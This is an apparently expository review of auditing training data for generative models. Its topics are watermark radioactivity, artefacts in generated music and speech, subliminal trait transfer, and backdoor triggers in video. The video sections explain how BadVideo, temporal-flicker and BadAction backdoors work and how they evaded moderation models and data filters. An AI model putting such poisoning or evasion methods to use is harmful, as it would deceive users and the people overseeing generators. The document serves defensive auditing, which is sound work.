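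The classifier's underlying score may still be useful for ranking. Alibaba's pipeline removes generated images from its general collection, but it also makes pairs of images to teach editing tasks for which real examples are scarce. It filters these pairs partly by how generated they look. This is a weak way to choose clean examples because detectors are unreliable, and a low score may mean only that the detector doesn't recognise that generator's images.

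Wang and colleagues also keep some imperfect images and describe the defects in their captions, so that the model learns to recognise defects and can avoid them. A trainer could try the same with style artefacts, for example by mentioning a picture's yellow cast in its caption. The trainer has to know about the artefact first, and the method doesn't suit a classifier that trains on labels alone.

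### Peaks in generated music

One artefact in generated music comes from the generator's arithmetic. Many music generators first produce a compressed sequence with far fewer values per second than the finished sound, then lengthen it in several stages. A common method, deconvolution, inserts zeros between the values and smooths the result with a learned filter.

Suppose a stage doubles the length of the constant sequence 5, 5, 5, 5 by inserting a zero after each value, giving 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0. The input was constant, but the new sequence alternates at every step. Inserting zeros copies the original spectrum to higher frequencies, centred on multiples of the original sampling rate. If a stage goes from 1,000 values a second to 4,000, any constant part of its input reappears as peaks at 1,000 Hz and at 2,000 Hz, which is the highest frequency that 4,000 values a second can represent.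 The smoothing filter would have to cancel these peaks exactly, but a learned filter usually only weakens them.

Afchar and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts*, proved that deconvolution layers produce small, regularly spaced peaks in the audio's frequency spectrum. The positions of the peaks depend on the generator's design, not on the music it was trained on. The researchers found the peaks in the output of open models and of the commercial services Suno and Udio. A simple detector based on these peaks was more than 99% accurate in several tests.

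These peaks are a far more specific clue than a general impression of smoothness, because their spacing can point to a type of generator. But they are easy to disturb. Playing a recording 5% faster moves every peak up by 5%, so a detector that expects fixed positions may miss them. A generator without such layers may not leave these peaks at all.

A new model trained on this music could learn to reproduce the peaks in addition to any that its own layers create, though no published experiment appears to have tested this. An auditor can find the peaks by averaging the spectra of many songs, which blurs the melodies together but leaves peaks at fixed frequencies, and can then filter those frequencies out.

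### Synthetic speech as training data

For speech, the most direct measurement is to train one recogniser on real recordings and another on synthetic ones, then compare how many words each gets wrong in real speech. *Beyond Oversmoothing* (Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell, 2024) reported that, in its best result, the recogniser trained on synthetic speech made 1.46 times as many errors, the lowest ratio published at the time. At that ratio, if training on real speech gives 10 errors in 100 words, training on synthetic speech gives about 15. Yet listeners often judge synthetic speech to be natural, much as people admire generated pictures that make poor training data.

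Over-smoothing is one suspected cause. A speaker can say the same sentence in many ways, and a speech generator trained to minimise its average error tends towards a blend of them, with less variation than any real speaker has. Diffusion models don't average this way, and Minixhofer and colleagues found they made better use of extra hours of speech and extra speakers. A large gap remained, so over-smoothing can't be the whole explanation.

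An auditor can repeat this comparison on a small scale with a few hours of real speech and the same amount from the synthetic set. The ratio measures the harm, which a detector of synthetic speech cannot do, but it won't identify the artefact responsible.

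## Watermarks that pass from generated images into the next model

Watermarks offer a controlled way to test whether an invisible signal in generated pictures survives training. A generator's owner adds the watermark deliberately and has a program that detects it. With a colour cast or an odd texture, it can be hard to say exactly what a second model has inherited, because nobody chose the signal. After a second model trains on watermarked pictures, the owner can run the detection program on that model's output. Researchers call a watermark radioactive if they can still detect it there. Unlike the triggers that a compromised generator passes on, a watermark isn't meant to change what any model does.

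### Detecting a mark with a key

*BitMark for Infinity* (Kerner, Meintz et al., 2025) describes a watermark for Infinity, an autoregressive image generator, which means it produces a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones. Infinity's pieces are bits (zeros and ones), which a decoder turns into pixels. BitMark divides the four possible pairs of neighbouring bits into a green list, 01 and 10, and a red list, 00 and 11. Whenever Infinity generates a bit, BitMark slightly raises the probability of the value that completes a green pair. This mostly changes bits for which neither value was much more likely, so picture quality hardly suffers.

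To check a picture, the owner converts it back into bits, counts the green pairs and computes

z = (C − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where C is the number of green pairs, T is the number of all pairs and γ is the share expected by chance, here one half. If 5,200 of 10,000 pairs are green, z is 200 / 50 = 4, and chance alone would produce a value that high about three times in 100,000. In one test, 57.6% of the pairs in marked pictures were green. Each picture has over 300,000 bits, so the average z was 87.8, compared with 0.2 for unmarked pictures.

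The secret key is anything required for detection that outsiders don't have. For BitMark, it is the green list and Infinity's encoder, which turns pictures into bits. In *SERUM*, Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2026) instead use a fixed noise pattern. They mix it in equal parts with the random noise a diffusion model starts from, then train a small network to recognise the resulting pictures.

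Most of these studies report the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of unmarked pictures exceed it, then measure the share of marked pictures that do. Guessing would score 1%. A detector that scores 30% misses most individual pictures, but it is good enough to test a model, because 100 of the model's pictures would give about 30 detections, compared with about one by chance.

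### From the first model to the second

*Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) compares five watermarks. In the basic experiment, one model generates watermarked pictures, a second model trains on them, and the detector examines the second model's pictures. Some of the diffusion models worked directly on pixels, while others were latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, which work on a version of the picture compressed by an autoencoder. For the autoregressive generators VAR and RAR, the researchers designed WIAR, a green-list watermark.

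The table combines their results with those for BitMark and SERUM. The last column gives the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate.

| Watermark | First model | Second model | Detected in the second model's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Pixel diffusion | Pixel diffusion | 82.2% |
| Tree-Ring | Latent diffusion | Pixel diffusion | 80.39% |
| Tree-Ring, PRC, Stable Signature | Latent diffusion | Latent diffusion | 1% |
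| WIAR | VAR | VAR | 36.1–38.1% |
| WIAR | RAR | RAR | 29–36% |
| BitMark | Infinity | Infinity | 99.7% |
| BitMark | Infinity | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 98.9% |
| BitMark | Infinity | VAR | 24.2–25.8% |
| BitMark | Infinity | RAR | 3.3–4.3% |
| SERUM | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 1.4, LoRA | 52.30% |
| SERUM | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 1.4, full fine-tuning | 77.12% |
| SERUM | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SANA, full fine-tuning | 96.76% |

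LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, which probably explains why less of the watermark passed into the model. SANA is another diffusion model.

Meintz and colleagues concluded that watermarks do not pass between latent diffusion models. Detection stayed at chance even after 800 rounds of training on a single marked picture. BitMark's 98.9% and the SERUM results show that this conclusion holds for the watermarks the group tested, but not for latent diffusion models in general. BitMark needed only 1,000 marked pictures, and SERUM needed 5,000.

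How well BitMark's watermark passes to a model with a different architecture depends heavily on the architecture. The paper's main text gives only the 98.9% figure for Stable Diffusion, and the much lower figures for VAR and RAR are in an appendix. Kerner and colleagues suggest that VAR and RAR inherit less of the watermark because they generate images from a category name instead of a written description.

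The figures for RAR may not show any inheritance. In 1,000 pictures, a rate of 3.3% means 33 detections, well above the 10 expected by chance, but this comparison assumes that the second model would have a false positive rate of exactly 1% if it had trained on unmarked pictures. *HMARK*, a 2025 study of another watermark, ran this control. Its detector wrongly flagged about 2.9% of pictures from the original model and 6.07% from a model fine-tuned on the same pictures without the mark. The samples were small, but fine-tuning alone may raise the rate from 1% to 3% or 4%. Kociszewski and colleagues report no such control for SERUM, though a shift of a few points could not explain rates of 52% or more.

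To guard against memorisation, the test of Stable Diffusion 1.4 used the version with the lowest error on pictures it had not trained on, because a model that has memorised a marked picture will reproduce the mark too. In all the experiments in the table, every training picture carried the mark. Marked pictures might make up a tenth of a real collection, and these results don't show how much of the mark would then come through.

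### What makes a mark persist

The autoencoder removes some marks before training begins. The detector found Recipe's mark in all the marked pictures, but detection fell to chance after the pictures passed once through Stable Diffusion 2.1's autoencoder. Recipe places its mark in the fine detail that these autoencoders damage.

The Tree-Ring, PRC and Stable Signature watermarks survive the autoencoder but do not carry over to the next model. By elimination, Meintz and colleagues attribute the loss to the training itself, in which the model adds noise to compressed images and learns to remove it. They point out that CtrlRegen, a removal attack that regenerates an image from noise in compressed form, can also erase Tree-Ring and Stable Signature.

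CtrlRegen separates the other marks in the same way. After the attack, detection was between 4.4% and 17.8% for WIAR, which did not pass into a latent diffusion model. Detection was 99.64% for SERUM and, after a variant of the attack, 91.6% for BitMark, and both of these marks did pass. An auditor might therefore be able to predict whether a signal will reach a latent diffusion model by redrawing some of the images and checking whether the signal is still detectable, without training a model. So far the evidence for this comes from five watermarks, and BitMark's results with RAR show that the receiving model also matters.

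BitMark changes the picture at every scale, from coarse layout to fine texture, and Kerner and colleagues attribute its persistence to this. Generators such as RAR build a picture from tokens, each standing for a small part of it, and each of Infinity's tokens is a group of 32 bits. Marking bits also helps because they survive re-encoding better than tokens do. When the researchers decoded Infinity's pictures and encoded them again, only about 2.4% of the tokens were unchanged, compared with 77.4% of the bits. WIAR marks tokens and derives each green list from the tokens before it, so one changed token can also give the detector the wrong list for later tokens. WIAR didn't pass between VAR and RAR at all, and it passes on less well than BitMark even between identical architectures, which may be because of these token changes.

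*HMARK* offers a more general explanation, which is that a generator learns what its training pictures have in common. It therefore learns a change that they all share, whereas changes that differ from picture to picture tend to cancel out. HMARK's watermark adds the same shift to every picture's representation in the h-space, the deepest layer of a diffusion model's network, which represents content more than individual pixels. In a portrait, the shift might slightly change the person's age or make-up. SERUM also uses one pattern for every picture.

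*Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) put the watermark directly into the compressed images, so the autoencoder was no longer an obstacle. Generators fine-tuned on these images learned to produce the watermark themselves. The detector read 94.78% of the hidden bits correctly from a diffusion model and 89.13% from an autoregressive one, compared with 50% for guessing. This test was easier than the others because the trainer wanted the watermark to persist and chose where to put it.

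### Which diffusion watermark came first

Kociszewski and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, SERUM is the first demonstration that watermarked outputs of diffusion models are radioactive. As worded, this is wrong, because the comparison by Meintz and colleagues, which they cite, had already found Recipe and Tree-Ring each in about 80% of a second model's pictures. Both second models, however, worked on pixels and produced pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels. Among these watermarks, SERUM is the first shown to pass from one latent diffusion model to another. That result is more useful because latent diffusion produces pictures people want.

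In *HMARK*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2025) make the narrower claim that theirs is the first watermark in the semantic h-space that is radioactive, robust, hard to see and able to carry several bits. They tested it by fine-tuning a pixel diffusion model that generates faces, and acknowledge that latent diffusion models "may require additional training". So *HMARK* doesn't already establish SERUM's result.

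HMARK's detection accuracy of 98.57% cannot be compared directly with SERUM's lower figures, because the two measures are different. HMARK's is the share of correct answers on equal numbers of pictures from the fine-tuned model and the original one, so guessing would score 50%. Li and colleagues also tested Recipe, and its accuracy after fine-tuning was about 51%. Meintz and colleagues had found Recipe in 82.2% of pictures when they trained small models from scratch, so a mark that persists in one training set-up may disappear in another.

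### Sound and video

Epple, Shilov and colleagues (2024) ran the best-controlled experiment on audio in *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models*. They fine-tuned one copy of the music generator MusicGen on watermarked recordings and another on the same recordings without watermarks. Both copies then continued 200 watermarked song openings. Any difference between their outputs had to come from training, though a model might need a watermarked opening before it produces the watermark.

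Simple tones carried over, and the results suggest that tones too low for people to hear could also carry over. AudioSeal, a standard inaudible watermark, did not. Epple and colleagues suspect that MusicGen's tokenizer, which compresses sound into tokens, removes it, much as an autoencoder removes Recipe's mark from pictures. Applying AudioSeal several times to the same recording made the watermark easier to detect in the model's output but also more audible. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) cites a benchmark in which this kind of compression was the hardest test for audio watermarks, even those trained to withstand it.

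*Hidden Echoes Survive Training in Audio To Audio Generative Instrument Models* (2024) reports that models of instrument sounds reproduce faint echoes hidden in their training recordings. In *LambdaMark*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), the Toronto group behind HMARK, apply their approach to sound. They shift a recording's representation in the same direction at every moment, and the detector averages over time to find that direction. They could detect the mark in the output of three audio generators fine-tuned on marked recordings.

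For video, no published experiment appears to have trained a second model on marked clips. *VideoShield* (2025) embeds a mark during video generation, but it tests only whether the mark can be read back and whether it reveals later edits. The nearest evidence comes from SERUM, where a video generator turned marked pictures into 19-frame clips and the detector found the mark in 58.20% of the final frames. That generator had not trained on marked pictures, so the mark came from the input picture.

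### What an auditor can learn with and without the key

An auditor who has the key can check a large collection quickly. SERUM's detector processes 5,000 pictures in 2.5 minutes on one A100 graphics card, so a million would take a little over eight hours. RingID, an older watermark whose detector has to reconstruct each picture's starting noise, would take almost 20 days. SERUM can also give each user of a generator a separate mark. In a test with 9,045 users, it identified the right user for 99.79% of unaltered pictures, so an auditor could use it to trace a suspicious batch to the account that produced it.

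A radioactive mark identifies a family of models more reliably than a single source. If the detector finds BitMark in a picture, the picture may come from Infinity or from a model trained on Infinity's pictures, and an auditor tracing a compromised generator would need other records to tell which. Kerner and colleagues want both kinds of picture flagged, because they designed BitMark to help owners keep their models' direct and indirect output out of future training data. Finding no mark proves little, since the pictures may come from a generator that doesn't use one.

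An auditor without the watermark key can still check whether a dataset's pictures differ from unmarked ones. *Finding needles in a haystack* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that needs only a reference collection of unmarked pictures and no knowledge of the watermarking method. Its AUC was above 90% for most collections with a single kind of watermark and above 70% for those with several. For synthetic data, the reference pictures would have to share the generator's style but lack its watermark, and few buyers of a finished dataset could obtain such pictures.

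An auditor who knew to check for BitMark could easily find the version used in these tests. Only two of the six ways to divide the bit pairs into equal lists give a strong signal, and the encoder of the tested Infinity model is public. The auditor could encode a few pictures, count the 01 and 10 pairs, and find too many. But nothing visible in the pictures would suggest this check, and a model can inherit the pattern from 1,000 of these pictures.

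## Video, where a trigger can be spread over time

A trigger in a video can consist entirely of how each frame differs from the next, so an auditor who checks the frames one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022), in *A temporal chrominance trigger for clean-label backdoor attack against anti-spoof rebroadcast detection*, describe a simple example. They attacked a model that decides whether a camera is seeing a live face or a replayed recording. Their trigger makes the blue in the picture fade and return in a regular rhythm, by multiplying every blue value in frame j by

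(1 − Δ) + Δ cos(2π(j − 1) / T)

where Δ sets the strength and T is the number of frames in a cycle. If Δ is 0.07 and T is 4, a blue value of 100 becomes 100, 93, 86 and 93 in successive frames, then 100 again. Any one of these frames could come from a camera with a slightly different colour setting, and Guo and colleagues judged the flicker imperceptible at this strength.

Sampling a few frames can hide the signal completely. If an auditor samples one frame a second from a video with 24 frames a second, exactly six of these cycles pass between samples, so every sampled frame shows the same amount of blue. The auditor could instead average the blue within each frame of the video and run a Fourier transform on the resulting sequence. The flicker should appear as a sharp peak, though flickering lamps would produce peaks too.

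### What else video adds

Ordinary video faults can also serve as triggers. Hammoud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Look, Listen, and Attack*, used lagging frames, motion blur and compression glitches, with wrong labels on 10% of the clips. The attacks succeeded at least 97.2% of the time on three datasets. Many genuine clips lag too, so an auditor should count how often each fault occurs in each class and look for any fault that is common in only one.

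The soundtrack needs its own check. A trigger in only the picture or only the sound succeeded at least 92.2% of the time in models that merge features from both before classifying the clip. The success rate fell to between 63% and 78% in models that classify picture and sound separately and then combine the results. The timing between picture and sound could in principle also be a trigger, for example if the sound always started a fifth of a second late. No published work appears to have tested such a trigger or a detector for it.

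Video also contains far more data per example. A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second has 240 frames, and at 224 by 224 pixels they contain about 36 million numbers.

### False alarms, frame by frame

An auditor could run an image detector on all 240 frames and reject the clip if it flags any of them. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of clean frames. If its errors were independent, the share of clean clips rejected would be

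1 − 0.999²⁴⁰ ≈ 21%

But neighbouring frames are almost identical. If a striped shirt triggers a false alarm in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. The detector still flags 0.24 frames per clip on average, but they are concentrated in fewer clips. If a false alarm typically lasts one second, or 24 frames, only about 1% of clean clips contain one (0.24 / 24). In the extreme case, where the detector flags either every frame of a clip or none, the figure is 0.1%.

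Rejecting only clips with at least three flagged frames hardly reduces false alarms when each alarm lasts about a second, because nearly every alarm covers more than three frames. If errors were independent, the same rule would lower the false positive rate from 21% to 0.2%. The auditor should therefore measure the false positive rate on whole clean clips instead of calculating it from the single-frame rate.

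### BadVideo

*BadVideo* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of backdoors in text-to-video generators. When the prompt contains the trigger, the generator produces the requested scene but adds unrequested content that becomes harmful only as the clip plays. The study fine-tuned two generators, LaVie and Open-Sora, on 1,000 clips, a fifth of them poisoned, and tested three kinds of hidden content. Volunteers then watched a sample of the output and judged whether it contained the hidden content.

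| Hidden content | Attack success, LaVie | Attack success, Open-Sora |
|---|---|---|
| An offensive word, split between earlier and later frames | 92.3% | 79.5% |
| A background object that turns into something insulting | 91.6% | 83.3% |
| A gradual shift to a disturbing atmosphere | 90.2% | 93.5% |

Unlike a faint perturbation, this content is visible to people, at least when they know what to look for. It can still be missed because nobody watches every clip and automatic checks tend to examine frames separately. According to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's video generator Sora checked one frame per second for harmful content.

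Four models that can examine pictures were tested on backdoored videos. The two designed for safety checks, Omni-Moderation and Llama Guard 3, detected none. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, detected 12%, or 52% when its instructions warned that harmful content might unfold over time. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the warning raised detection from 0% to 12%.

GPT-4o detected 2% of the videos from one frame, 25% from eight and 52% from sixteen, while the time per video rose from 2.8 to 12.6 seconds. The study gives no false positive rate for this test, so the 52% may have come with many false alarms. Newer models may well do better, but no one appears to have published a repeat of the test.

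Another check used a model to look for anything in the frames that the prompt didn't mention. It flagged 18% of 50 backdoored videos and 22% of 50 clean ones, so it was useless for telling them apart. Every generated video contains details that aren't in the prompt.

Attempts to disable the backdoor also failed. After further fine-tuning on clean data, the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time. Small changes to the prompt left the backdoor working, and large ones ruined the requested scene.

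None of these tests examined the training clips, where the poison might be easier to find. If a fifth of the clips are poisoned, an auditor who watches ten at random has an 89% chance of seeing at least one poisoned clip. But no published study appears to have tested an automatic filter on the training set of a text-to-video generator.

### Filters tested on training videos

The earliest test of filters on the training data of models that recognise actions in videos is in Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020), *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*. They first tried an existing clean-label attack for images, which succeeded 78.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 1.1% on UCF-101, a collection of clips showing 101 kinds of action. Their own attack used a small patch in the corner of the frame, optimised against a trained model, and succeeded 82.2% of the time.

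Spectral signatures removed 28 of the 30 poisoned clips, which made up 30% of their class. Zhao and colleagues argue that even a few remaining clips could keep the attack working, but they don't report retraining on the filtered data. The trigger was visible in every frame, so the test doesn't show whether spectral signatures can find a trigger spread over time.

Filtering looks much less effective in later tests. On UCF-101, Hammoud and colleagues found that activation clustering caught none of the clips that used lag or motion blur as the trigger, and about a third of those with each of three image triggers. It wrongly flagged 13% to 15% of the clean clips. In *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues spread a faint trigger across the whole clip. Activation clustering found none of the poisoned clips and flagged 9% of the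 clean ones.

Activation clustering more likely failed because of the amount of poison than because the trigger was spread over time. In the same study, it also found none of the clips with an ordinary patch in every frame. Li and colleagues poisoned 20% of the dataset and gave all those clips the label of one class, which originally held about 1% of the data. By the formula given earlier for mislabelled images, poisoned clips then made up about 95% of that class, but activation clustering assumes that they are a minority.

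In the test by Hammoud and colleagues, the share was about 91%. Their version of activation clustering compared the clusters with trusted clips, which should have reduced the problem, so the poisoning rate may not explain the whole failure. In both cases, though, counting the clips per class would have exposed the attack, because the target class had grown to more than ten times its normal size.

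Tests on finished models give better evidence that timing matters. Neural Cleanse flags a class as suspicious if its score exceeds 2. Li and colleagues found that the target class scored between 3.4 and 269.2 for five triggers added frame by frame, but only 0.1 for the trigger spread over time.

### A detector that measures timing

No published detector appears to have been both designed for temporal triggers in ordinary training videos and tested on them. The closest is in *Temporal Poisoning* (Riaño, Picek and colleagues, 2026), which uses recordings from event cameras. These cameras record when each pixel becomes brighter or darker, instead of taking whole frames. Each change is called an event.

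The attack moves events to different times but keeps the number at each pixel the same, so adding up the events over the whole recording gives the same picture. A detector that works from this total therefore cannot find the trigger. The attack is also clean-label, and at least one version succeeded every time in five of six combinations of dataset and model.

Riaño and colleagues therefore built a detector that divides each recording into 16 equal intervals and calculates the share of events in each. Each interval has 6.25% of the events if they are spread evenly, but a single interval has 100% if the attack squeezes them all into it. The detector measures how uneven the shares are, how far they differ from those in the average clean recording, and whether the whole pattern has shifted in time. It sets its limits using 2,000 clean recordings.

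At a false positive rate of 1%, it found every recording with either of the two effective triggers, on all three datasets. It also found 93% to 94% of those with a third trigger, which rarely worked as an attack. Spectral signatures detected the poison reliably in only some of these settings.

The detector needs no trained model, so an auditor can run it before training. However, the researchers chose its measurements to suit the triggers they tested, and they warn that an attacker could design a trigger that leaves those measurements unchanged.

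An auditor of ordinary video could measure how much the picture changes in each part of a clip. This should work against the attack described in *BadAction* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), because the poisoned training clips move normally and then stop. The attack targets a generator that users steer with camera movements. In 91.0% of tests, a particular sequence of movements made the picture freeze and stop responding to the user.

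To count successes, Wu and colleagues measure the average difference between neighbouring sampled frames after the trigger, on a scale where identical frames score 0. They count a video as frozen if it scores 0.27 or below, the lowest score among 100 normal videos. An auditor could apply the same measure to successive parts of each training clip, but it would also flag genuine clips that end on a still shot. Nobody appears to have tested it as a filter.

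### What a video pipeline checks

Developers of video generators already filter their training clips, mainly for quality. Kandinsky Lab's *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) describes how one developer prepared more than 250 million video scenes. After cutting videos into scenes of 2 to 60 seconds and removing small or duplicate ones, the pipeline runs several checks:

| Check | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Watermarks | Five evenly spaced frames |
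| Amount of text | Three evenly spaced frames |
| Objects | Five frames |
| Too little or too much change | Two frames a second |
| Movement of camera and objects, changes in light and colour | The video, using a model trained for this |

Other models score technical and aesthetic quality. The text check removes scenes with too much writing, so it would probably let through a single word split across two parts of a clip. It examines three of the 240 frames in a ten-second clip at 24 frames a second.

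The check for too little change compares successive sampled frames and averages the result over the scene. This could miss a clip that freezes halfway, because the movement in the first half raises the average. It would also miss the four-frame blue flicker, because frames sampled twice a second are exactly three cycles apart and so always fall at the same point in the flicker. The model that scores changes in light and colour seems most likely to respond to a flicker, but no one has published a test of whether it does.

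The pipeline uses a model to write a new caption for each scene, which might disrupt BadVideo by accident. If these captions replace the supplied ones, the trigger word disappears from the training data, and the new generator can't learn to associate it with the hidden content. But the poisoned clips would still be there, so the generator might sometimes reproduce that content without a trigger. New captions also wouldn't remove a trigger in the video itself.

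People watch only a small part of the collection. For the final stage of training, Kandinsky Lab had annotators and experts in film and visual arts assess 93,296 high-quality scenes. The strictest selection kept 2,833. The experts were asked, among other things, whether the video was complete and its action clear, so they might well notice a billboard turning into an insult, but probably not a 7% flicker in the blue.

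## Traits passed on by training examples that look clean

A model can pick up a trait from training examples that have nothing to do with that trait. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, they told a language model (the teacher) to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After a second model (the student) was trained on those numbers, it named the owl as its favourite animal more often than before.

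Training examples can pass on a trait that an auditor wouldn't find by inspecting them. "Subliminal Learning" (Cloud et al., 2025) describes a language model that was prompted to love owls and then generated lists of numbers. Another copy of the same base model, fine-tuned on those lists, became more likely to name owls as its favorite animal, although nothing in the lists suggested owls. A yellow cast in a set of pictures is easier to audit, because an auditor who notices it can guess what a model trained on the pictures will draw.

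### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues also ran an experiment with images. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated it 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The experiment uses a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs that stand for nothing. Training the teacher on real digits corrects only the digit outputs, but the extra outputs also change because they depend on the same inner layers.

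The student started from the same random parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the teacher. It then learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs on 60,000 images of random noise. Its training data contained no digits or digit labels, yet it recognised 55.3% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Single runs ranged from 26.3% to 76.0%.

The effect depends on the teacher and student starting with the same parameters. In another replication, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, measured 75.2% accuracy with shared starting parameters and 9.5% without them. Training on noise also worked better than training on real pictures of digits, which they attribute to noise activating more of the network.

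### Why the starting point matters

The basic argument covers one small training step. Call the shared starting parameters θ, and suppose that training moved the teacher to θ + d. If d is small, the teacher's extra outputs differ from the student's by about Jd, where the matrix J records how much each output changes when each parameter changes. A training step that reduces the squared difference then moves the student by

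s = η JᵀJd

where η sets the size of the step. Multiplying s by d shows whether the step goes towards the teacher:

s · d = η ‖Jd‖²

A squared length is never negative, so the step cannot point away from the teacher. If the teacher's training changed the extra outputs, the step points partly towards the teacher, and a small enough step brings the student closer to it.

Suppose a network has only two parameters, both starting at 0, and its extra output for some noise image is their sum. Learning digits moves the teacher to (3, 1), so its extra output becomes 4. The student, which started from the same parameters, still outputs 0, and a training step towards 4 raises both its parameters equally, say to (0.5, 0.5). Its distance from the teacher falls from 3.16 to 2.55, although it has learned nothing about digits directly. A student that starts elsewhere differs from the teacher mostly for reasons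 unrelated to digits, so matching the teacher's outputs may not move it in a useful direction.

The argument strictly covers only the first training step, but the student's training took almost 300. Kitkana and Arora therefore compared every step with the direction that would improve digit recognition fastest. The steps had a component in that direction 78% of the time, but it was very small. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.0075. When they removed this component from each step, the student matched the extra outputs just as well but recognised only 10.1% of digits.

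That would be a good defence if computing the component didn't require knowing the trait. Kitkana and Arora also tried liminal training, an existing defence that keeps the student close to its original behaviour early in training, but accuracy fell only to 49.0%.

### Counting shapes and choosing pandas

In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) looked for the effect in models that answer questions about pictures. They fine-tuned a biased teacher on 2,000 pairs of animal pictures with questions such as "Which image would you use as a logo?" The training answer was always the target animal, such as the panda. They trained a control teacher on the same pairs, but with the target as the answer only half the time.

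Both teachers then looked at drawings of one to eight coloured shapes. They had to count the shapes and write eight two-digit numbers from a range set by the count, such as 25 to 49 for three or four shapes. For one drawing with four shapes, the biased teacher wrote 34 38 40 42 44 47 49 32 and the control teacher wrote 34 48 25 42 27 33 45 32, both of which are correct answers.

The researchers kept a drawing only if both teachers had counted correctly and followed the rules, and they checked that no answer named an animal. They then trained two students, both fresh copies of the original model, on the same 8,000 drawings, each with a different teacher's numbers. In the final test, each student chose among six animal pictures 1,200 times.

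The effect was largest in the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model. The biased teacher's student chose the panda 40.42% of the time and the control student 30.50%, a difference of 9.92 percentage points. Comparing the biased teacher's student with the 16.7% expected from guessing, instead of with the control student, would have made the effect look more than twice as large. The teachers for this model chose their targets at least 98% of the time, so the students acquired only a small part of the preference.

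How the teacher picked its numbers affected the results, but not consistently. The table shows the gap between the two students in percentage points.

| Model | Target | Teacher writes its most likely numbers | Teacher draws numbers at random from its probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Panda | +9.92 | +1.58 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Lion | +5.67 | +5.33 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Dolphin | +3.25 | +6.00 |

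For the panda, the gap grew steadily from 3.17 points with 512 examples to 9.92 with 8,000. The gap did not grow steadily for the three other models tested this way. Larger datasets also meant more training steps, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more training.

The study covers 48 combinations of model, animal and sampling method, so some would show a small gap by chance. When the researchers trained only the first language layer of the panda students, the biased student chose the panda 2.58 points *less* often than the control, and the confidence interval excluded zero. Gaps of two or three points may therefore come from ordinary differences between training runs.

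This especially weakens the results for faces. The researchers repeated the experiment with five features, such as beards and headwear. In the smallest model, the gaps ranged from 1.33 to 3.50 points, and most of the confidence intervals included zero. These figures don't fully support the claim in the paper's summary that facial preferences transfer.

The students also picked up some of the teacher's wording. The researchers compared explanations, with the animal names removed, for 334 panda questions where the biased teacher and both students chose the same picture. The biased student's explanation was closer to the teacher's in 168 cases, and the control student's was closer in 71.

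### From numbers to generated pictures

A model that learns an animal preference from number sequences can show that preference in the images it generates. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) gave each teacher model a system prompt (an instruction placed before every input) telling it to love something, such as cats, crimson or watercolours. They trained each student model on 100,000 number sequences from its teacher and on no images.

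The model the researchers used, Qwen3-VL-8B, is also the text encoder of the image generator Qwen-Image 2.1. The encoder turns the prompt into the representation that guides the picture. The researchers replaced it with a student model and left the rest of the generator unchanged.

| Student's trait | Prompt | Change in share of pictures with the trait (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | "My favorite cute creature." | +8.9 | 3.7 to 14.6 |
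| Owl | "A creature of the night." | +7.9 | 2.1 to 15.2 |
| Leopard | "A spotted animal." | +9.4 | 2.6 to 16.7 |
| Tiger | "A predator." | +4.2 | 0.5 to 8.3 |
| Colours | Nine prompts, such as "A rose." | +0.6 | 0.1 to 1.6 |
| Art styles | 16 scenes | +0.8 | 0.0 to 2.0 |

Across 15 prompts, the cat students raised the share of cat pictures by 5.3 percentage points. Colours and art styles hardly appeared, although training had changed the colour students internally about as much as the animal students. It had shifted the colour students' representations of unrelated photographs towards each student's colour.

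Amjith and colleagues attribute the difference to where in the prompt the change falls. A student adds roughly the same shift to the representation of every word, which can be enough to turn "a cute creature" into a cat. The colour of a dress, however, depends mainly on the representation of the word "dress". This isn't the whole explanation, because the colour still didn't appear when they applied a colour student's shift to the noun alone at eight times its original size.

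Students mostly pick up the teacher's subject rather than its attitude towards that subject. Students of a teacher told to hate cats also produced more cat pictures, by 7.8 points on prompts about a loved animal and 15.1 points on prompts about a hated one. For students of the cat-loving teacher, the increases were 16.5 and 25.2 points.

### What carried the trait

In all these experiments, the trait passed through numbers. In the digit experiment, the numbers were a network's extra outputs for random noise. Hatami and colleagues attached numbers to shapes drawn by an ordinary program, and Amjith and colleagues used images only to test the students. No published experiment appears to have tested whether an unrelated trait can pass through generated pixels, sound or video.

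The watermark experiments come closest to showing that clean-looking pictures can pass traits from one model to another. A second model trained on the generated pictures reproduced the signal hidden in them, but it did not acquire any other trait of the first model.

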